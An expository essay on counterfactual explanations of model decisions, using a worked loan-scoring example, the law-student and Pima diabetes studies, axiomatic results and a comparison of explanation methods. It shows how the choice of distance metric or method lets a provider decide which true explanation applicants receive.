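# Counterfactual explanations of model decisions: why there are many, and how the choice among them can mislead

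## What a counterfactual explanation is, and why one decision has many

A counterfactual explanation of a model's decision names something that would have had to be different for the decision to change. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, for example, the explanation might be that the model would have approved it had the applicant's income been 12,000 euros higher. Such an explanation doesn't require the bank to reveal how its model works or the applicant to understand it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this approach in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) because a modern model can have millions of interacting variables, which nobody could convey to a layperson. Huang and Grote report in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) that counterfactual explanations have since become the standard approach in machine learning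 for helping people understand decisions about them.

A refused loan usually has more than one such explanation. Wachter and colleagues made this point after their opening example, in which a person was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. Other changes might also have worked, so somebody has to choose which one to tell the person about.

### One applicant, many true explanations

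Suppose a bank's model looks at three features, meaning three recorded facts about each applicant: yearly income and outstanding debt, both in thousands of euros, and years in the current job. The model computes a score,

0.5 × income − debt + 2 × years,

and approves the loan when the score is at least 15. One applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 10 and 2 years in the job. The score is 15 − 10 + 4 = 9, six points short, and the model refuses. Real credit models are bigger and messier, but here anyone can check every claim by hand.

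The inputs that score exactly 15 make up the decision boundary, which separates the applications the model refuses from those it approves. With three features, the boundary is a flat surface in three-dimensional space, and our applicant is on the refused side. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the application for which the model would give a different, specified outcome, and which the bank reports as the reason for the actual outcome. It is valid if running the changed application through the model does change the decision.

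| Application | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 30 | 10 | 2 | 9 | refuse |
| Higher income | 42 | 10 | 2 | 15 | approve |
| Lower debt | 30 | 4 | 2 | 15 | approve |
| Longer in the job | 30 | 10 | 5 | 15 | approve |
| A bit of both | 36 | 7 | 2 | 15 | approve |
| Too small a raise | 40 | 10 | 2 | 14 | refuse |

If the bank told the applicant that an income of 40 would have been enough, its explanation would be invalid and false. The four changed applications that the model approves are valid, and all four explanations are true at the same time. There are others, because the model approves any mix of changes in which half the added income, plus the debt paid off, plus twice the added years comes to six or more.

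Each of these true statements gives the applicant a different picture of the bank. Someone who hears only about income cannot tell this model from one that ignores debt and job tenure and approves anyone who earns 42. Someone who hears only about debt might think the bank just wants debts of 4 or less. An applicant who gets all three single-feature explanations and a hint that the score is a weighted sum can work out the entire rule, because three points fix a plane. Companies have a commercial reason to reveal much less than that. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a large and varied enough set of explanations eventually reveals the model.

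A decision has even more counterfactuals when several other outcomes were possible. Lenders set interest rates as well as approving or rejecting applications, and Barocas and colleagues describe a careful borrower who wants a loan only at a low rate. If she receives a counterfactual that changes her income but not her debt, following it may get her an expensive loan, and she may not learn how to get a cheaper one or even that one exists.

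A stricter definition can sometimes reduce the number of explanations to one. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several types of counterfactual. One type is the "necessary reason", a combination of feature values whose absence changes the decision no matter what values replace them. In the paper's running example, one query has a single necessary reason but eight explanations of a looser type. However, necessary reasons do not always exist, and our applicant has none. Changing the income from 30 to 31 leaves the decision the same, and so do similarly small changes to debt and years. For a model built on numerical thresholds, an explanation has to include how far a feature must move, and many different changes can be enough.

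So somebody chooses which explanation to give, and three parties have a stake in the choice. The provider, here the bank, issues the explanation. The recipient is the person it concerns. An auditor is an outsider who checks it, such as a regulator or a researcher. The provider can run the model on any input, while the recipient normally gets only a sentence or two. An auditor with access to the model can confirm that the explanation is valid by feeding in the changed application and checking that the decision flips, but this test does not show whether the provider passed over an explanation that would have served the recipient better.

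*Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (2020) studies a decision maker who expects people to act on the explanations they receive. The decision maker therefore picks, from the explanations a person would follow, the one that benefits the decision maker most. The paper raises the objection that this looks selfish, since another valid explanation may be easier for the person to act on. Providers more often report the nearest counterfactual, the one that changes the application least, but which one is nearest depends on how the provider measures the size of a change.

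### A claim about the model, and none about the world

In ordinary speech and in much of science, a counterfactual makes a claim about causes, such as "had the driver braked, the car would have stopped." A counterfactual explanation makes a narrower claim about how the model responds to inputs. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts people because they are Capricorns. If you are a Capricorn, this person would trust you less if you had been born under another sign, whether or not star signs affect character.

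Holding everything else fixed makes the explanations easy to produce, since nobody has to work out how income, debt and employment affect one another in real life. It also means that a true explanation can be bad advice. Barocas and colleagues illustrate this with income and length of employment, and the applicant above provides a numerical example. Suppose the applicant is told that an income of 42 would have been enough, and takes a new job that pays exactly 42. The years in the job drop to zero, the score becomes 21 − 10 + 0 = 11, and the model refuses again. If the applicant had instead stayed for two more years and received a small raise to 34, the score would have been 17 − 10 + 8 = 15, and the model would have approved the application at a salary well below 42. The explanation was still correct, because it described a change in income with everything else held fixed, whereas changing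 jobs or waiting for a raise also changes the length of employment.

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) therefore distinguishes a "contrastive explanation", which identifies an input that would have led to another decision, from a "consequential recommendation", which identifies actions that would get the person there. The recommendation requires a causal model of how the features influence each other. It also provides an explanation, but the reverse does not hold. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) still makes this distinction. It introduces the field through Mario, a homeowner refused a loan for his renovation, and assigns different methods to his questions about what led to the refusal and what to do next. Wachter and colleagues knew of the problem and accepted it because they wanted to see how far one could get without accurate causal models, which are hard to build and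 harder to explain to the public.

### Three things people want from an explanation

Wachter and colleagues named three aims for an explanation: to help a person understand the decision, to give grounds for contesting it, and to show what would bring a better result in future. They thought counterfactuals could help with all three, and perhaps they can, but a single counterfactual seldom serves all three aims.

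Advice about the future is called recourse, meaning the changes a person could make to get a better decision next time. A good counterfactual for this purpose is one the person can reach without too much difficulty, and the difficulty varies from person to person. "Five years in the job" means our applicant must wait three years, which takes no effort but is useless to somebody who needs the money by spring. "Debt of 4" suits an applicant with savings. The bank knows little about these circumstances. Some valid counterfactuals offer no recourse to anyone. Huang and Grote give the example of a job applicant who learns that being three years younger would have secured an interview.

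To understand a decision, a person needs to know which features counted most, whether or not they can change them. American credit law has long favored this kind of explanation. It requires lenders to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal, and the official commentary suggests finding them by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. Neither comparison uses the decision boundary. Barocas and colleagues observe that this approach can conflict with the counterfactual one, because a method that searches for the easiest change tends to leave out whatever is hardest to change, even when that was the reason for the refusal. At worst, people come away believing they could have changed the outcome when the decision depended largely on their race.

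Contesting a decision means arguing that it rested on an error, or on something that should not have counted. To take errors first, suppose our applicant has paid off most of the debt and now owes 3, but the bank's file still shows 10. If the bank says "With a debt of 4 we would have approved you", the applicant can spot the mistake. But the bank could instead say "With an income of 42 we would have approved you", which is just as true of the file and wouldn't reveal the error. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, a mortgage applicant named Aisha whose recorded debt-to-income ratio is wrong. They conclude that counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding such errors, because nothing ensures that she gets the one that would help. The bank would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is right. That seems to me the right procedure, though it helps only when the fault is in the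 data.

That advice is hard to dispute, though it helps only where the fault lies in the data.

The other ground for contesting a decision is that it depended on a protected attribute, a feature such as sex or race that is not supposed to affect it. Huang and Grote imagine an employer's model that would have hired a man named Kenji if he had one more year of experience, which is the smallest change that works. The model would also have hired him if he were white. They argue that Kenji may rely on this second fact even though it is not the minimal change, and it is hard to see why a measure of distance should decide whether he has a complaint. The counterfactual about race is useless to him as advice because he cannot change his race, while the one about experience gives him no evidence of discrimination. Features that should not count tend to be ones people cannot alter, so the counterfactuals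 that support a complaint hardly overlap with those that support recourse.

Each counterfactual shows only one of the model's many dependencies. Wachter and colleagues warn that if a counterfactual changes a person's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

Even the right counterfactual may not be enough on its own. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. Huang and Grote note that his case requires the counterfactual "with a better test result, he would have got an interview" to be true. It also requires proof, which can't be obtained by querying the model, that his condition lowered his result and had little bearing on the work.

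### Two meanings of "Rashomon"

Huang and Grote call the existence of many true counterfactuals the "Rashomon problem", and other writers call it the "Rashomon effect". The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give a court very different accounts of one violent incident. The name already had another meaning in statistics, and the two are easy to confuse. Huang and Grote cite the statistician Breiman (2001) for their usage, although he used it in the other sense.

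Breiman wrote about data sets that many different models fit about equally well. In one of his examples, the aim is to find the best equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and generally many of them yield an error within one per cent of the lowest. He printed three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them, so which variables seem to matter depends on the equation chosen. He also reported that he trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, from different random starting points, and got 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy.

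Later work calls the collection of such models the Rashomon set. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) places two models in the same set if they differ by no more than a chosen threshold on every performance measure the developer cares about. Breiman's sense also appears in research on counterfactuals, such as *ElliCE* (2026), which is about finding recourse that holds across a whole Rashomon set.

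Plainer names avoid the confusion. Multiplicity of counterfactuals means that one model has many valid counterfactuals for one decision, as with the loan above. Model multiplicity means that one data set supports many nearly equally accurate models, which differ in their decisions or their explanations. The film fits model multiplicity better, because two equally good models can disagree about the same applicant, whereas the statements about income, debt and years in the job don't contradict each other. The two also need different remedies. If a bank published every valid counterfactual its model has, the applicant would still not know whether an equally accurate model trained on the same records would have refused the loan.

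## The first nearest counterfactuals, and how the distance picks the answer

The practice of reporting the nearest counterfactual goes back to Wachter and colleagues, and most later methods follow it. It requires a distance, a formula that sums changes in different features into one number. Whoever writes the formula has to decide how many euros of income equal one year in a job, because no fact about the world determines this.

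### The search, term by term

Training a model usually means keeping the data fixed and adjusting the model's internal weights until its predictions match the recorded outcomes. Wachter and colleagues turned this around: they keep the weights fixed and adjust the input. Call the actual input x, the changed input x′, the model's output for the changed input f(x′), and the desired output y′. The search looks for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

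λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second is the distance between the two inputs. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The search finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the model's output is close enough to the desired one.

The loan model shows why λ has to rise. Suppose only income may change, the target score is 15, and each extra thousand euros adds 1/15 to the distance. With λ at 0.1, the best compromise is an income of about 40.7, which scores 14.3 and is still refused. With λ at 1 the income is about 41.9, and with λ at 10 it is just under 42. The search approaches the boundary without reaching it, so the bank must round up and run the model again before telling anyone the result.

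With a complicated model, the search can also stop at a solution that is better than those around it but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search several times from random starting points and keep the best result. They suggest the other results could serve as a varied set of explanations.

They recommend measuring distance by dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation and adding up the results. The median absolute deviation of income, for example, is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the median income. For incomes of 20, 25, 40, 55 and 200, the median is 40 and the gaps are 20, 15, 0, 15 and 160, so the median absolute deviation is 15. It would still be 15 if the richest person earned 2,000. The standard deviation, a more common measure of spread, is about 67 for the original five incomes and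 would be much larger after that change.

Dividing by the spread makes a change count as small if people commonly differ by that much. Using absolute changes also tends to produce sparse explanations, which change few features and are easier to communicate. If the formula squared the changes, one change of 2 would add 4 to the distance, while two changes of 1 would add 2 in total, so the search would tend to spread a change across features. With absolute changes, both options add 2, and the search can put the whole change into the feature that moves the score most per unit of distance.

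If more than half the records have the same value for a yes-or-no feature, its median absolute deviation is zero and the distance formula divides by zero. Someone then has to choose a replacement number by hand, and for a feature like race, that number affects how readily the feature appears in explanations.

### Law students and diabetes patients

Wachter and colleagues tested three distances on a data set of law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, grade average before law school and entrance exam score. Fairness researchers use this data because models trained on it are biased against Black students. The predictions are scaled so that 0 is average, and each student's counterfactual shows what would have to change for the prediction to be 0. For a student predicted to do better than average, the counterfactual is a weaker record.

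These are the results for three of their five students, with the grade average first and the exam score second:

| Student and prediction | Actual record | Squared changes, unscaled | Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | Absolute changes, scaled by median absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, 0.54 | 3.7 / 48.0 | −1.6 / 45.9 | 3.5 / 33.1 | 3.7 / 32.4 |
| Black, −0.77 | 3.3 / 28.0 | 5.3 / 28.9, and white | 3.4 / 33.4, and white | 3.3 / 33.5, and white |
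| White, −0.57 | 2.7 / 18.3 | 8.4 / 20.6 | 2.9 / 34.1 | 2.7 / 34.9 |

The unscaled distance gives absurd answers, including a negative grade average. Grades vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a huge change in grades adds little to a distance that ignores the units. Scaling fixes this, and switching to absolute changes gives answers that don't change grades at all. The counterfactuals in the last column can be written as sentences such as "If your LSAT was 34.9, you would have an average predicted score".

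The data record race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the first searches returned meaningless values such as 0.9 and −0.3. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran each search twice, once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and took the closer result. Under all three distances, the explanations for both Black students in their sample changed their race to white. The explanations for the three white students did not change race.

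The white students' counterfactuals left out the effect of race, which can be estimated from the printed numbers. In the last column, the third student gains 0.57 from 16.6 exam points, or about 0.034 per point. At that rate, the Black student's 5.5 extra points account for about 0.19 of the 0.77 gain, which leaves about 0.58 for race. Being recorded as white therefore raised the model's prediction by as much as roughly 17 exam points would. The first student, predicted at 0.54, would have dropped to about average if only the recorded race had changed to Black. The unscaled search found almost exactly this change before the race value was forced to 0 or 1, with race at 0.9 and the other two features nearly untouched. The final answer instead has a grade average of −1.6, which is about 30 times as far away by the same formula. So the printed counterfactual seems not to be the nearest one,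 and the student learns nothing about race from it.

The second example used a database of women of Pima heritage and a network that predicts their risk of diabetes from eight variables, such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. Wachter and colleagues used only their preferred distance and kept every value within the range of the training data. They asked what would give each woman a risk score of 0.5. One woman would score 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level were 154.3. Another woman's explanation changed two values, her glucose to 158.3 and her insulin to 160.5. Both explanations are short and easy to check against the model, but neither woman can directly set her insulin level.

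### The loan applicant under three scalings

The law students' explanations changed partly because the formula changed from squares to absolute values. The loan example shows that a change in scaling alone is enough to change the explanation. Any one of three changes gets the applicant approved: 12 more in income, 6 less in debt, or 3 more years in the job. The table divides these changes by three different sets of numbers. The spreads are invented, but as can happen in real data, a few high earners push up the standard deviation of income.

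| Scaling (income, debt, years) | Income +12 | Debt −6 | Years +3 | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (1, 1, 1) | 12 | 6 | 3 | 5 years in the job |
| Median absolute deviation (15, 8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.50 | debt of 4 |
| Standard deviation (30, 9, 3) | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 | income of 42 |

Allowing mixtures of changes would not affect the result. This model adds up its features with fixed weights, so when distance is measured by absolute changes, no mixture is nearer than the nearest single change. The same model refuses the same person in every row, and the bank could truthfully call each of the three explanations the nearest.

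Each scaling sets an exchange rate between years in the job and income. The unscaled version treats a year in the job as equal to 1,000 euros of income, the second version as equal to 7,500 and the third as equal to 10,000. Barocas and colleagues give the example of two competing lenders whose training data differ. A year of employment is equivalent to \$5,000 of income under one lender's data and \$10,000 under the other's, so the two could explain similar refusals differently even if both use the same formula.

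Small differences in the data can change which counterfactual is nearest. In the second row, income becomes the nearest change if its median absolute deviation rises from 15 to just above 16. That could happen if the bank computed the deviation over all its customers instead of recent applicants, which it might have good reason to do. The unscaled row is even more sensitive. If the bank records employment in months instead of years, the change of 3 becomes 36 and debt becomes the nearest change.

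Scaling by the median absolute deviation also produces an explanation that lets the applicant spot an overstated debt in the bank's file, while scaling by the standard deviation hides the error. Wachter and colleagues defend absolute changes partly because they want people to be able to check their data for errors. They suggest treating errors in different features as independent, with large errors much rarer than small ones. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, the nearest counterfactual is also the most probable set of errors that would explain the refusal. But this works only if the scale for each feature reflects how large its recording errors tend to be, and you can't infer much about how often clerks mistype income from how much it varies between applicants.

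An auditor who has the formula, the spreads and access to the model can recompute the whole table, but an applicant who receives only one sentence cannot tell which row it came from.

### What the distance leaves out

Wachter and colleagues called their formula a "sensible first choice" and expected people to refine it for each task. Barocas and colleagues doubt that any formula based only on the spread of the training data can be adequate, because the features in a model are not actions. Someone told that a higher income would have helped might look for another job, ask for a raise or work more hours, and each takes a different amount of time and effort. Barocas and colleagues imagine a person who could qualify with either \$5,000 more income or six more months in the job. If getting the raise would take six months of grueling work, the person may as well wait. If the person needs credit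 now and has a better-paid job on offer, income is more useful to mention.

A better distance would therefore measure how much money, effort or time a change takes, but the lender cannot see much of what determines this. Barocas and colleagues give the examples of people who are sick, have a new baby or are saving to go back to school. They also point out that a change can affect other parts of a person's life. Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in their current one because a lender would like a longer employment record, whereas a higher income would help with many things besides the loan.

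The lender could try to learn all this, but Barocas and colleagues describe the result as a paradox. To give advice that respects a person's autonomy, the lender would have to collect intimate information about health, family and plans, which itself reduces that person's autonomy. Barocas and colleagues compare this to hiring a lawyer, to whom people also hand over private information and important decisions. Unlike a lawyer, though, a lender usually has no legal duty to act in the client's interest. They suggest exploring such a duty for companies that issue explanations.

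A nearest counterfactual can also mislead because it lists only what should change, not what should stay the same. For the applicant who changed jobs for a higher salary, a fuller explanation would have included staying in the same job. The applicant may not know that the model considers employment history.

The path to the counterfactual can also be a problem. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that favors people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more. Someone who aims for three years but waits until five or more to apply could end up worse off. The loan model here has no such reversals, since more income always helps. In a model that had them, the distance between two points would not show them.

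### Constraints and real cases

A common fix is to restrict which features the search may change. Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, use three categories from earlier work. A bank balance may change freely, race may not change, and a credit score may change only as a result of other changes, because nobody can alter it directly.

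Such constraints prevent useless advice, but they also change the answer. If the bank rules that applicants cannot act on their years in the job, the nearest counterfactual under the unscaled distance changes debt instead of employment. A constraint on race can also hide discrimination. If Wachter and colleagues had told their search never to change race, the Black student with an exam score of 28 would have had to gain all 0.77 points from the exam. At the rate worked out above, that means a score of about 50, higher than the top score of 48 among the five students. The student would have received a valid explanation that covered exam results and left out race, although the model penalized Black students by the equivalent of 17 exam points.

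Another fix addresses counterfactuals that resemble no real case. Wachter and colleagues saw this danger in image recognition, where a change too small for a person to see can switch a model's answer. The changed image lies just outside the range of real images, and they concluded that whether a counterfactual is possible matters at least as much as how close it is. Williams and colleagues show that the problem arises even in simple linear regression, where the usual search can end in regions with almost no data. They instead treat the actual and changed inputs as a pair drawn from the same population. Someone still has to choose the number between 0 and 1 that controls how similar the two must be.

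Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, give a test for whether real data support a counterfactual. The counterfactual passes if a continuous path connects it, without crossing the decision boundary, to a training example that the model correctly assigns to the same class. Suppose a model approves nearly everyone in one large region, and also approves inputs in a small isolated pocket that contains no real applicants. A counterfactual in the pocket is valid, but it fails the test and reflects a quirk of training. Laugel and colleagues argue that an explanation unrelated to any existing medical case would be useless, and perhaps dangerous, to a physician using a diagnostic tool.

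To measure how common such pockets are, they sampled many points around each case, as far out as the nearest correctly classified example with the other outcome. They then checked which of the sampled counterfactuals they could link to real data through a chain of small steps. Depending on the data set and model, between 29 and 81 percent of cases had at least one unsupported counterfactual nearby. The highest figure came from data on criminal reoffending, where on average about 27 percent of the nearby counterfactuals were unsupported. The loan model has no pockets because its approved region is all connected.

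Existing search methods mostly avoided counterfactuals that lacked support from real data when tested on the reoffending data. Laugel and colleagues ran three methods on the harder cases, where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals lacked this support. Between 94 and 98 percent of the results for reoffending were supported, but on a small data set about iris flowers the figure fell to 63 percent for two of the methods. The method that looked for the nearest counterfactual never did better than the other two. This fits their suggestion that a search can find better-supported counterfactuals by accepting a larger distance.

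Going further from the boundary can create a different problem. In a companion paper, *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) compared two methods on one iris flower. They divided each result's distance to the nearest real example of its class by that example's distance to its own closest neighbor. The nearest-counterfactual method scored 0.82, so its result was about as close to real data as real examples are to one another. The other method, which maximizes the model's confidence within a distance limit, scored 12.98. Its result was far from any real flower, even though the method had done as well or better in the test of connection to real data. "Plausible" can therefore mean at least two things, connected to real data or close to it, and a provider who promises plausible explanations has to pick one.

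### Could a regulator fix one distance?

A regulator could remove providers' freedom to choose the distance by prescribing one for everybody. Lenders could then no longer pick a distance after seeing which explanations it produces, and auditors would know exactly what to recompute. Applicants could also compare explanations from different lenders.

Prescribing Wachter's formula would not be enough, however, because each lender would still compute the spreads from its own data. The regulator would also have to set the exchange rates between features, for example by counting a year in the job as 7,500 euros of income. It would need rules for handling yes-or-no features and features that only some lenders use, and for deciding which features may change. Regulators could do this, since they already write detailed technical rules. But the rates would still be wrong for many people, because the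 same change takes more effort for some than for others.

There is also little evidence that the usual formulas measure what people value in an explanation. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility and how satisfying they were, then compared the ratings with seven standard measures, including total change and the number of features changed. The correlations were generally weak and varied strongly between data sets, and combining more measures did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings. With 25 to 30 explanations per data set, the study could reliably detect only large correlations and may have missed moderate ones. The participants also had no decision of their own at stake. Still, the study gives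 a regulator little support for justifying one distance by its appeal to users.

*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that the distance used for explanations may not match the similarity between cases that the model relies on, and that the properties people want from a counterfactual may conflict with those any distance must have. If so, a better distance formula would not help. The paper calls how to find other measures of similarity an open question and says that designing one directly on the features is no easier than finding a good distance.

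Wachter and colleagues were reluctant to settle on one distance. They noted that philosophers have long disagreed about how to measure closeness between possible worlds, and said the choice should depend on the case, including the person's capabilities and which features can change. They often preferred to give several counterfactuals rather than only the closest. Barocas and colleagues ask for less than a common distance. They say companies should at least disclose how they generate their explanations, and the law should require it. Disclosure seems a more defensible starting point than a common distance. A standard distance would be a useful baseline for auditors, but requiring every explanation to use it would give many people advice that does not suit them, and would still fail people like the white law student whose explanation left out race.

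### Properties that cannot all hold

A regulator could instead list the properties a good explanation should have and let providers meet them however they like. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* shows that some reasonable lists are impossible to satisfy. It defines nine properties and proves that seven combinations of them cannot all be satisfied together.

One of these combinations would appeal to anyone designing a rule for lenders. It requires that every person gets an explanation, that the explanation names only values the person does not already have, and that those values change the decision whatever happens to the other features. No method can meet all three requirements in every case. In the loan example, an income of 42 leads to approval only if debt and years in the job stay the same. The bank could instead promise approval for an income of 43, a debt of 9 and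 3 years in the job, which scores 18.5. That promise is safe because it fixes every feature, but it requires the applicant to change more than necessary. For some models and some people, even this kind of promise is impossible.

Another conflict arises when everyone who received the same decision must get the same explanations. No method can always do this and also ensure that each explanation is nonempty and lists only values the person lacks. A lender that wants to tell all refused applicants the same thing must accept that some explanations may be empty or include values the applicant already has.

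The compatible combinations give five types of counterfactual. The paper illustrates them with a model that chooses an outing for a friend based on the temperature and her favorite activity. The model picks the beach whenever the weather is hot. It picks the mountains if the weather is mild and she likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema.

| Type | What the explanation names | Does one always exist? |
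|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Values that every case with this decision has | No |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Values of this case that change the decision if anything else replaces them | No |
| Global sufficient reason | Values that rule out this decision in every case | Yes |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | New values that rule out this decision whatever else changes | No |
| Credulous sufficient reason | New values that change the decision if everything else stays the same | Yes |

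Suppose it is freezing, the friend likes reading, and the model picks the cinema. "If it were hot, the model would not have picked the cinema" is a sceptical sufficient reason, since the model always picks the beach in hot weather. "If she liked skiing, the model would not have picked the cinema" is only a credulous one, because it is true on this freezing day, but in mild weather the model picks the cinema even for people who like skiing.

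Every distance-based method the paper reviews, including Wachter's, produces credulous sufficient reasons. Changing the distance changes which of these reasons a person gets, but none of them is guaranteed to hold if other features also change. The paper also proves that if a method always returns an explanation, and that explanation names only new values that change the decision in the given case, then the method is equivalent to ranking the possible explanations and reporting the top ones. These three properties do not determine how the valid explanations are ranked, so the provider chooses the ranking.

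Credulous reasons always exist unless a provider limits explanations to features people can change, in which case there may be none. For example, if only a different age would have changed the decision, a person who asks what to do gets no answer. The paper concludes that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. It bases this on earlier psychological research into what people prefer and does not test the five types on anyone.

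The paper's results on computation matter most to auditors. For models that can be written as logical formulas over yes-or-no features, checking that a proposed change flips the decision takes time proportional to the number of features. Checking that no closer change would also flip it is co-NP-complete, meaning no known method can do it quickly in every case. This second check can be much easier for some kinds of model, and for the loan it takes a few lines of arithmetic. But for a complex model, an auditor may be able to confirm within seconds that an explanation is true and still have no practical way to confirm that it is the nearest, even if everyone agrees on how to measure distance.

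## Twelve explanation methods compared on forty data sets

A company that wants to issue counterfactual explanations can download one of many published programs, each of which comes with a distance formula, a search procedure and default settings. Whoever picks the program therefore also decides how to measure distance, how to scale the features and what counts as realistic, perhaps without considering these questions.

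In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024), Brughmans, Melis and Martens measured how much depends on this choice. They took 40 data sets with two possible outcomes each and trained a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on each. They then ran 12 explanation methods on 200 cases per model, producing 192,000 explanations. Ten of the methods produce counterfactuals. The other two, Anchors and SHAP, are popular alternatives. Anchors looks for a rule that is enough to determine the decision, such as that the model refuses anyone over 35 with a monthly income below \$5,000. SHAP gives each feature a number for its contribution to the model's score, and Brughmans and colleagues treated the seven largest contributions as the explanation.

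### One refused applicant

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, show what switching methods does for one person in a set of Australian credit data. The model used 14 features and refused the application. Goethals and colleagues mention ten counterfactual methods, but their table has nine, and one of those found no counterfactual. These are the features that each method changed:

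| Method | Features changed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| SEDC | bank account | 1 |
| DiCE | other investments | 1 |
| CBR | time at residence, bank account | 2 |
| NICE, for sparsity | time at residence, job status, employment time, savings | 4 |
| NICE, for proximity | age, time at residence, job status, employment time, savings | 5 |
| NICE, for plausibility | age, time at residence, home status, occupation, employment time, housing expense, savings | 7 |
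| NICE, basic version | the seven above and job status | 8 |
| WIT | all of them | 14 |
| GeCo | none found | – |

The data set stores its values as codes (one counterfactual has an age of 278), so the feature names are more informative than the numbers. The bank could truthfully tell this applicant that a different entry for the bank account would have been enough, or it could say the same about other investments. These two explanations share no features, so a bank with only SEDC and DiCE could keep any feature it liked out of the explanation.

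Goethals and colleagues also point out that the bank could make any feature appear in the explanation by switching methods, but this is true only because of WIT. The other methods never change sex, time at bank, liability or account reference. WIT looks up the nearest real record with the other outcome, and here that record differs from the applicant's in all 14 features. SEDC's counterfactual changes only the bank account value, to the same value as in WIT's record, so the other 13 changes were unnecessary. WIT's answer is therefore not evidence that the model took sex into account. To mention liability, the bank would have to send the applicant all 14 changes.

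### Why the methods give different answers

Part of the reason is that the methods were designed for different goals. Brughmans and colleagues sort the ten into four designed only to keep the change small, either in total size or in the number of features changed, and six designed to make the result plausible as well. With random forests, the version of NICE designed for sparsity changed 16 percent of the features on average. GeCo changed 74 percent, and WIT changed 45 percent because two real people rarely match on many features.

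Methods with the same aim can still search differently. DiCE and the proximity version of NICE both mainly try to keep the total change small. Yet with random forests, on average more than half of the features that at least one of them changed were changed by only one. NICE copies its new values from a real record. All four versions in the table above use the same record and differ only in which values they copy. DiCE, with the settings Brughmans and colleagues used, tries random changes and then restores as many features as it can to their original values.

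A method's name doesn't fully identify the search that was run. Brughmans and colleagues list DiCE among the methods that improve a candidate through many small calculated steps, but their settings show that they ran its random version. The method they call GeCo was another option in the DiCE software, one that repeatedly combines and alters candidates and keeps the best. An auditor who knew only that a lender used DiCE might not be able to reproduce its explanations. Some methods can also give a different explanation each time they run, which gives a provider another way to choose among explanations.

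The methods also differ in realism, because a record assembled by a program, unlike a real one, may be impossible. Brughmans and colleagues give an example from the Adult data, census records from which models predict whether someone earns more than \$50,000 a year. For a widowed woman of 26, SEDC produced a man who has never married and whose family role is "wife". GeCo, which is supposed to favor plausible cases, produced a married 17-year-old with no schooling beyond fourth grade who, the model predicts, earns over \$50,000. Six of the nine counterfactuals for this woman changed her race or sex. Those from DiCE and two versions of NICE changed neither, so a provider who wanted to avoid mentioning race or sex could have chosen any of these three methods.

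### How much control the provider gets

Brughmans and colleagues measured this control mainly by the share of features that at least one explanation leaves out and the share that at least one includes. For the refused applicant, both are 100 percent. Without WIT, the second share would drop to 10 of 14, or 71 percent.

These are the averages over all 40 data sets, in percent:

| Measure and model | Four closeness methods | Six plausibility methods | All ten counterfactual methods | With Anchors and SHAP |
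|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can be left out, random forest | 97.0 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Can be left out, neural network | 97.8 | 98.4 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Can be included, random forest | 37.4 | 57.5 | 62.1 | 73.9 |
| Can be included, neural network | 35.6 | 59.2 | 63.3 | 72.8 |

A provider with all ten methods can leave out almost any feature, because 99.6 percent of features are avoidable. For the Australian and German credit data, the figure rounds to 100 percent with both models. The measure makes hiding a feature look a little easier than it is, because it also counts features that the model ignores and no method would mention anyway. A stricter test would count only features that affect the decision.

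Including a chosen feature in an explanation is harder than leaving one out. For the average applicant in the Australian credit data, about nine of the 14 features appeared in at least one of the possible explanations. The applicant in the table is unusual because all 14 did. This second measure is also an imperfect measure of disagreement. If every method changed all the features, it would be 100 percent even though the methods agreed completely on what to mention.

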